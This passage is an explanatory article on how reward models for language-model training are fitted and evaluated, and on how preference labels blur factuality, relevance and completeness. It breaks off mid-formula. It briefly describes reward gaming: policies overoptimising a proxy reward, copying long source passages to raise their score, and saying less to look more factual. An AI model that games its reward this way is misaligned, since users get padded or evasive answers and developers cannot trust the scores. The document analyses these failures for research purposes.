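# Reward model accuracy and the factuality, relevance and completeness of the answers it trains

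## How reward models are trained, scored and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Some versions take two answers and pick the better one. Developers need these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer a training run produces. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the *policy*.

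*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to get a starting policy. Contractors then compared answers, mostly from that policy, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to change the policy so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

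### Three qualities of an answer

People who use the trained policy want answers that are correct, to the point and complete. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) sorted the errors in long answers along these lines in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. One of their test questions asks who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen afterwards, so an answer that names only one of them is correct but incomplete.

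*Factuality* is how far the statements in an answer are correct and supported. "Borden until July, then Meighen, who governed until 1926" contains a factual error, because Meighen lost office in December 1921 and returned only for a few months in 1926. One of the models in the study made roughly this mistake. *Relevance* is how far an answer keeps to the question, without repetition or digression. "Borden until July, then Meighen, who led the Conservative Party again in 1941" is true, but the detail about 1941 is irrelevant to the question. *Completeness* is how much of the required information an answer includes. "Arthur Meighen" is correct and relevant but incomplete, because it omits Borden, who governed until July.

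Judging either factuality or completeness requires a source to check the answer against. Wu and colleagues gave annotators a set of passages for each question and told them to rely only on those, so a true statement that the passages didn't support counted as a factual error.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

Suppose a labeller sees the Canadian question with two answers. Answer A is "Robert Borden until July 1920, then Arthur Meighen" and answer B is "Arthur Meighen". The labeller prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the label form one *preference pair*.

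A reward model needs many thousands of comparisons between pairs of answers. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time, which produced comparisons faster because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model itself usually starts out as a language model. Developers take off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and replace it with an output of a single number, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. To connect that number to the labeller's choice they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

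$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

Here $y_A \succ y_B$ means that a person prefers A to B, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.4, the formula predicts that a person would choose A about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, which equals the log odds of choosing A over B. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score means little by itself. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that sample answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

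Training then searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

With A scoring one point higher than B, the Canadian pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If A scored one point lower than B, the loss would be 1.31, and the training step would raise A's score and lower B's.

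Many newer reward models write text before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides reward models into discriminative models, which output the single number described above, and generative models, which write text. A generative reward model that writes a critique and then grades or compares answers is a *judge*. The reward system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, includes a judge that is a reasoning model. It compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the answer wins, which the developers convert into a Bradley-Terry win rate. The system also has a judge for research reports, which works through a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. The reward from a rubric is usually a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria (Shan and Shao, 2026,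 *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

Reward models have changed more than the way they are scored. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write their own criteria and give a verdict on each before choosing an answer. For the main comparison with other reward models, they still counted how often the final choice was right.

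### Pairwise accuracy

That count is *pairwise accuracy*. The developer keeps some preference pairs out of training, has the reward model score both answers in each, and takes the share of pairs in which the preferred answer comes out higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one right answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%. It has domains for factuality and staying on topic, but none for completeness.

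A reward model cannot predict human labels perfectly, because labellers disagree with each other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models did about as well, matching those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

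Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If three reward models all give answer B a score of 0.40, and give answer A scores of 0.41, 1.40 and 5.40, their losses on this pair are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.007, but their accuracy is identical. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress this property in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* because the size of the gaps matters a good deal once training starts. Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, so misordering two nearly equal answers lowers accuracy as much as scoring an answer with an invented date above a correct one.

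### Improving answers with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The policy generates $n$ answers to the Canadian question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires generating and scoring $n$ answers for each one delivered. Here too, only the order of the scores matters, particularly at the top of the list of this policy's answers, where a single bad answer with a very high score is enough to spoil the result.

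*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the policy itself. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the loop repeats with new prompts and new answers. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from anything the reward model saw in training, so developers usually add a penalty for distance from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues write the standard objective in essentially this form:

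$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second:

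$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start of training has a log ratio of about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, it therefore needs 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Some theoretical work replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $K$, and the policy maximises reward while keeping its KL divergence below $K$.

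Best-of-n sampling also moves the distribution of answers, even though no weights change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the distance with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0.64 for the best of 4 answers, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The distance grows slowly because every answer still comes from the starting policy.

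A reward model can also score answers before training begins. Frick and colleagues had the starting policy write 16 answers to each prompt. For each reward model, they labelled the top-scoring answer "chosen" and another of the 16 "rejected". They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without using a reward model during training.

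### Testing the reward model and testing the policy

In all of these uses, the reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, which training or selection maximises in place of the answers' true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes true quality as a reward that is "never observed". *Overoptimisation* means continuing to increase the proxy reward after true quality stops rising.

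Researchers can evaluate the reward model itself or a policy trained with it. Testing the reward model on fixed preference pairs gives its pairwise accuracy. To test the policy, researchers can, for instance, ask people to compare its answers with another model's or to mark the false statements in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends combining the two kinds of evaluation and points out that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

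Users care about the policy, but researchers often evaluate only the reward model because training and testing policies is expensive. To find out which reward models train the best policies, Frick and colleagues generated 128,000 answers, trained a separate policy for each of nine reward models, and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Collecting 12,190 votes took six days, and the expense kept the team from testing more reward models. By contrast, computing a new reward model's accuracy on their 16,038 labelled human comparisons requires no policy training or new votes, so a developer can repeat it after every small change.

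The shortcut is sound only if accuracy on fixed pairs predicts how good the trained policy will be. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), measuring accuracy on a fixed dataset was common practice even though this link had not been validated. One reason to doubt the link is that benchmark pairs usually contain answers from other models, whereas during RL the reward model scores only *on-policy answers*, meaning answers from the policy in training. These answers change as the policy does. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the two sets of answers differ a lot.

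Checking the prediction with human raters at every stage of training would cost even more. Gao and colleagues needed many measurements of small effects, so they replaced the humans with a *reference reward*, a stronger score that stands in for true quality (papers often call it the "gold" or "ground-truth" reward). For this they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimise answers against one of the smaller models and measure the reference reward at any point.

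The set-up allows experiments that would be too expensive with human raters, but it is less realistic. The labels have none of the disagreement found among real labellers. The reference model also learned from human preferences, so if it overrates, say, confident false statements, and the smaller models inherit this flaw, the resulting answers will be counted as an improvement. The reference reward is also a single overall number, so when it rises, the answers might have become more accurate, more complete, or just more like what the reference model scores highly.

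## What a single preference label leaves out

A labeller who compares two answers may spot a wrong date in one and a missing name in the other, but the label used to train a reward model records only which answer she preferred. If she prefers "Robert Borden until July 1920, then Arthur Meighen" to "Arthur Meighen", she may have wanted the complete answer, thought the shorter one was wrong, or just liked the longer one. The label is the same in each case. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe this as compressing a rich judgement into one comparison, and warn that a reward model may learn surface patterns such as politeness instead of quality.

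### One hundred pairs and two qualities

Suppose a developer tests two reward models on 100 preference pairs. One model scores only factuality and the other scores only completeness. In 80 of the pairs, the preferred answer is both more factual and more complete. In the remaining 20, one answer is more factual and the other is more complete. People choose the more factual answer in 10 of these and the more complete answer in the other 10.

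| Pairs | Number | Factuality-only model is right | Completeness-only model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is better on both | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Conflict, people chose the more factual answer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Conflict, people chose the more complete answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% |

The two reward models have the same accuracy, although they disagree on every one of the 20 conflicts.

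Rewarding only factuality would train a very different policy from rewarding only completeness. Suppose a question calls for ten facts, and the policy has a 95% chance of getting each of four facts right and a 50% chance on each of the other six. If it states only the four, 95% of its statements are correct on average, but the answer contains just 3.8 of the ten facts. If it states all ten, the answer contains 6.8 correct facts on average, but only 68% of its statements are correct. Leaving out the six doubtful facts raises the factuality reward and lowers the completeness reward, so a policy trained only on factuality learns to say little, while one trained only on completeness learns to guess.

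Accuracy is no more informative when the reward combines the two qualities. Let the reward be $r = w_f f + w_c c$, where $f$ and $c$ are an answer's factuality and completeness, and suppose for simplicity that the answers in every pair differ by one point on each. Any positive weights order the 80 easy pairs correctly. In the 20 conflicts, a reward model with $w_f > w_c$ always ranks the more factual answer higher and is right 10 times, while one with $w_c > w_f$ is right on the other 10. With equal weights the scores tie, and guessing is right 10 times on average. Accuracy is therefore 90% for any positive weights.

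The Bradley-Terry loss is more sensitive here because it predicts that people choose the more factual answer in a conflict with probability $\sigma(w_f - w_c)$, which matches the even split only when the weights are equal. In real data, the gaps also vary in size and the splits are rarely so even, so labels contain some information about the trade-off. But much of that information comes from the pairs in which the qualities conflict, and these pairs may be a small part of the dataset.

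Even with a perfect estimate of equal weights, we wouldn't know why people split 10 to 10. Half of them might always want caution and the other half coverage. Or everyone might want caution on medical questions and coverage on travel questions, or the labellers might have been guessing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training treats such conflicts as noise around one shared opinion. They show that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This voting rule, called the Borda count, favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that a narrower majority prefers. Many developers reduce each pair to its majority vote before training, which also discards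 how close the vote was.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices are insufficient for learning how people's tastes for different answers are correlated, so collecting more pairs does not always help. For example, people might split 50–50 on every pair drawn from two thorough answers and a brief one. If their tastes for the three answers are unrelated, a third of them will pick the brief answer as the best of the three. If half of them like thoroughness and the other half like brevity, half will pick it. The pairwise data are identical in both cases, but the paper proves that best-of-three choices can distinguish them.

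A label also contains no information about a quality on which the two answers don't differ. If all the answers in a dataset were equally complete, no number of labels would show how much people value completeness. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the differences that do occur a dataset's "measurable preferences".

### What people reward in practice

The 100-pair example assumes that labellers can tell which answer is more factual. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well human ratings reflect errors, using 900 answers from four language models and from human writers. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, irrelevant material, repetition and refusal of a reasonable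 request. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups mattered because people who had just filled in the error checklist gave overall scores that correlated more closely with the errors.

The researchers then used Lasso regression, a linear model that shrinks weak predictors to zero, to estimate how much each error lowers the overall score. Six of the ten kinds of error had an effect. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt (for instance, a summary that changes what the article said) lowered it much less. The other four kinds occurred in under 1% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

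People might give factual errors a low weight because they don't mind them or because they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that failing to notice is a large part of it. The team generated 1,500 more answers, some with hidden instructions to sound confident or hesitant. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the authors carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

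| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the authors' ranking. The authors checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between the crowdworkers' ratings and the authors' is far too large for a few answers to explain.

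The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and looking for seven kinds of error in each. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall ratings. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they probably gained some of their advantage in factuality by being less complete.

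When asked in the abstract, participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, gave "factual and informative" answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared such stated priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. Length, which the survey had not asked about, correlated most strongly with high ratings, and participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. Still, people who ranked a quality highly tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. The factuality finding concerns perception only, since nobody in the study checked whether the answers were true.

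The weight people give to each quality also varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds a small set of recurring differences between answers, and estimated how each difference affected the labels when answer length was held constant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often among Reddit users, but answers that asserted a definitive opinion won 8 points less often in the PRISM dataset. A developer who mixes such datasets may be training on contradictory labels. The team left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might dominate the labels there, so these results don't show how much weight people give to correctness.

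Some evidence is more favourable to the labellers. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) examined people's choices between rationales, the explanations that models give for their answers. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of those choices. Perhaps a faulty step in an explanation is easier to spot than a wrong date in a news summary, which a reader can only catch by looking it up.

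Language models can supply the labels instead of people, but their labels reflect different preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people and model judges agreed on roughly 70% of pairs in a combined dataset and only about 30% in Reddit discussions of law and academia. The Reddit users liked answers that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such answers. An answer with sources is easier to check, so a developer who cares about factuality might well prefer the Reddit users' labels.

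A reward model can also get better at predicting labels without getting better at judging facts. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. When they added four features (the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal), the best score rose to 0.84, though none of these features measures whether the answer is factually correct.

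### How far labellers agree

Labellers often disagree about the overall choice, as we would expect if they weigh the qualities differently. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports agreement of nearly 80% between human annotators and gives 60–75% as a range for comparison. Language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Their labels are consistent, but that consistency could come from a shared bias towards confident prose.

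When labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer, researchers often measure agreement with the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one labeller gives score $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The squared term makes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" count far more than one between "better" and "slightly better". *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. The labellers' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs.

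Published datasets often show much higher agreement because their makers have removed labels and pairs on which annotators disagreed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) began with three to five labels per pair and a kappa of 0.489. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filtering on a later dataset of 40,476 pairs and report 0.890.

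Filtering for agreement surely removes some careless labels that would add noise to training, but it may also remove the pairs that contain the most information about trade-offs. Suppose several people had labelled each of the 100 pairs and had disagreed mainly about the 20 conflicts. Filtering would leave the 80 easy pairs, and the factuality-only and completeness-only reward models would both score 100% on them.

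### The case for one label

Single labels have advantages. People are much better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes it good, and Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason for learning from comparisons. People choosing between two answers can draw on tacit knowledge and weigh subtle trade-offs. The HelpSteer3-Preference team gives the example of a story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter and there is no correct answer to check against. The same question, "which is better?", also works for a legal explanation or a piece of code.

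Any fixed list of qualities will miss some of what people want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both answers are factual, relevant and helpful but only one meets the particular user's requirements. On a five-point scale, human graders gave the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting those requirements and the rejected ones about 1.5. A single choice by that user would reflect this difference, but a checklist of general qualities would miss most of it. Reward models that average over users detect it less reliably. Without access to the user's history, their highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. Even that figure may slightly overstate how well they detect a user's requirements, because the preferred answers also scored slightly higher on the general qualities.

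Comparisons can also be more precise than ratings. The labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. When the ratings were equal, the labellers still showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases. Extra ratings did not make a better reward model by the usual measure. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 92.4 for one trained on five qualities. A model trained to write out the labellers' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, against 90.0 for one trained on the verdict alone. But RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, so these scores don't show which reward model would train the more factual policy.

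Developers can also tell labellers how to resolve conflicts. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, labellers should put following instructions first, correctness second, then formatting and clarity, and should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. If the answers are otherwise tied, they should choose the shorter one. If the labellers in the 100-pair example had always put factuality first, the factuality-only model would have scored 100% and the completeness-only model 80%, so the test would have told them apart. But the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines treat an incomplete answer as less correct, so they don't make clear which answer should win when one contains an error and the other omits something.

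### Rating the qualities separately

Instead of a single preference label, a dataset can record several judgements of each answer. *HelpSteer* (2023) rated 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected the same five ratings for 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, with at least three annotators for each answer.

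Separate ratings for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity add information that a preference label lacks. If two answers score 1 and 0 for correctness, a preference label records only that the first is better, while the ratings show that both are bad. Ratings can also show that the preferred answer was less coherent but more correct. A reward model that learns to predict verbosity separately is less likely to treat an answer as good because it is long.

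In HelpSteer2, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness and only 0.060 with verbosity. Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, found that factual errors had a low weight in ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators worked under much closer supervision, with at least two human reviews of each annotation, and the dataset's makers eventually discarded about half of all annotations. Careful labelling may well make ratings reflect factual accuracy more closely.

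The correlation might also be partly a halo effect, since the same people rated both qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in their attention check, which showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can still be true. An annotator who finds an answer unhelpful may likewise rate it as less correct.

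HelpSteer2's correctness rating covers both accuracy and completeness, so an answer with an invented date can receive the same score as one with a missing name. Even five ratings would therefore not reveal the 20 conflicts in the 100-pair example.

Reinforcement learning then needs a single number again. To train policies, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five predicted ratings into a "goodness score":

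$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

In this sum, one point of correctness counts as much as about 1.8 points of coherence for every prompt, whether the user wants a drug dose or a birthday poem. Two answers with the same goodness score can have quite different individual ratings, and the score doesn't favor either one during training. The team chose these weights for their pairwise accuracy, because they best separated the chosen from the rejected answers in RewardBench. In the 100-pair example, pairwise accuracy is the same for every choice of positive weights.

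In a weighted sum, a point of correctness also counts the same at every level, so enough coherence can make up for any error. A reader who would reject any answer with a dangerous error, however well written, has nonlinear preferences. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that treating such preferences as linear can distort both the ranking of items and the apparent importance of each criterion.

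In one experiment, the HelpSteer2 team used the goodness score to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's scores rose slightly on three tests of general helpfulness. Its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can tell correct statements from incorrect ones, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The team suspects that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. If so, the drop may be due more to the test format than to the policy's knowledge.

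## Separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness

A correctness rating of 2 out of 4 shows that something in an answer is wrong, but not which sentence. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark where each error occurred. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and used all three to train a policy. Later researchers have reused the data and the reward models.

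### Marking errors in place

The questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, and each has accompanying Wikipedia passages. The dataset built from them, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The team first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. This starting policy then wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and annotators marked the errors.

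Annotators highlighted spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that the passages contradicted or didn't support. If a span was irrelevant, they didn't check whether it was true. They also marked passage sentences containing information the answer should have included, and wrote a corrected answer. Of the highlighted spans, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factually wrong or unsupported. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

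Two annotators independently labelled 300 answers. They agreed on whether there was a factual error in 92% of sentences, on relevance in 83% of sub-sentences, and on completeness in 85% of answers. The same annotators also gave the usual preference labels, choosing between two answers without giving reasons, and agreed less often. The detailed labels took no longer than the preferences, about six minutes per question.

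### Three reward models and one sum

Each reward model scores a different length of text. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text between commas or semicolons, and doesn't see the passages. The factuality model reads the passages and gives +1 or −1 to each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number, which can take any value. During training, the policy receives this reward for each token $t$ (a word or part of a word):

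$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}\big[t = T_j^k\big]\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ stands for the quality, and $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores. The policy receives the score $R_k$ for segment $j$ at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

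The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy answers that it takes longer, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. The second is relevant and true, and gets 0.8. The answer also gets 0.3 for completeness at the end. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer one score, −0.35 in this example, which doesn't show which sentence was false.

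### What the accuracies mean

The team reports an accuracy for each reward model, but the accuracies are for different tasks. The last column below shows the accuracy of guessing. For relevance and factuality, guessing means always giving the more common label in the training data, and for the other two models it means choosing an answer at random.

| Reward model | Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
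| Relevance | Does this sub-sentence have an error? | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | Does this sentence have an error? | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Which answer leaves out less? | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | Which answer did people prefer? | 57.2% | 50% |

The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but 3,411 of its 5,011 training sentences had no error. On similar data, a model that never reported an error would be right about 68% of the time. The factuality model is therefore about 10 points better than guessing, while the relevance model is about 17 points better. Neither figure is comparable with the accuracies on pairs, because a classifier has to decide whether a sentence meets a fixed standard, while a model that compares two answers to the same question only has to rank them.

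Completeness and overall preference can be compared more directly, since both accuracies count correctly ordered pairs. Wu and colleagues take the gap of nearly 14 points as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific flaw. This is plausible, but the labels also come from different sources. People chose the preferred answers, while the team generated the completeness pairs automatically, by checking which passage sentences each answer shared with the annotator's corrected version. An automatic rule is more consistent than human judgement, so some of the gap may be due to cleaner labels. (Other researchers later varied the accuracy of these three reward models to see which versions trained the best policies.)

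In a sample of 20 sub-sentences that the relevance model got wrong, all contained background information, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was relevant. Many of the factuality model's mistakes were on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages. If the model wrongly flagged many of these sentences as errors, the policy could get a higher reward by copying the passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes this problem in summarisation, where automatic measures of faithfulness favour text lifted from the source, and apparent gains often come from copying.

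### How the trained policies compared

Annotators checked answers to 200 test questions. A policy trained on overall preferences made far fewer factual errors than the starting policy, but its answers contained more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The policy trained with three reward models did better on factuality and relevance than either of them. Its answers were more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

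Annotators judging overall quality on 200 questions preferred the policy with three rewards on 61 (30.5%) and the preference-trained policy on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the policy with three rewards is better overall. Chance alone would much less often produce a gap as large as the one in completeness, where it won 39 comparisons and lost 19.

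The comparison also changes two things at once, because the new rewards both separate the three qualities and arrive sentence by sentence instead of at the end. Another experiment in the paper suggests that timing alone matters a good deal. The team trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, applying the same toxicity detector either to the finished text or after every sentence. The toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Some of the improvement on QA-FEEDBACK may therefore come from locating the errors rather than from separating the qualities.

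### Removing one reward at a time

Leaving out one of the three rewards gives the clearest evidence that they have different effects. In the table below, relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the reward models judged free of errors, and factuality is the same share for sentences. Completeness is an average score with no natural unit.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average tokens |
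|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, answers grew to 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200, because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. This is unsurprising given the reward formula. A true but irrelevant sentence receives 0.5 for factuality, so without a deduction for irrelevance, each one added raises the total reward. With the relevance reward, the same sentence receives a total of 0.2 if it has one clause and -0.1 if it has two.

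Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, drew less on the passages and made many more errors. One question asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. In the passages, about $2 billion is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the factuality reward gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship. The policy trained with all three rewards explained what the figure covered. The policy trained without the relevance reward recounted the wreck and the salvage and gave the total cost twice.

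These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so the real gains may be smaller. The scores are better evidence of losses, such as the fall in relevance from 0.516 to 0.249, which the copied answers confirm.

Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall, two standard measures from information retrieval. If $S$ is the set of things an answer states and $N$ is the set of things the question calls for, then

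$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap N|}{|N|}$$

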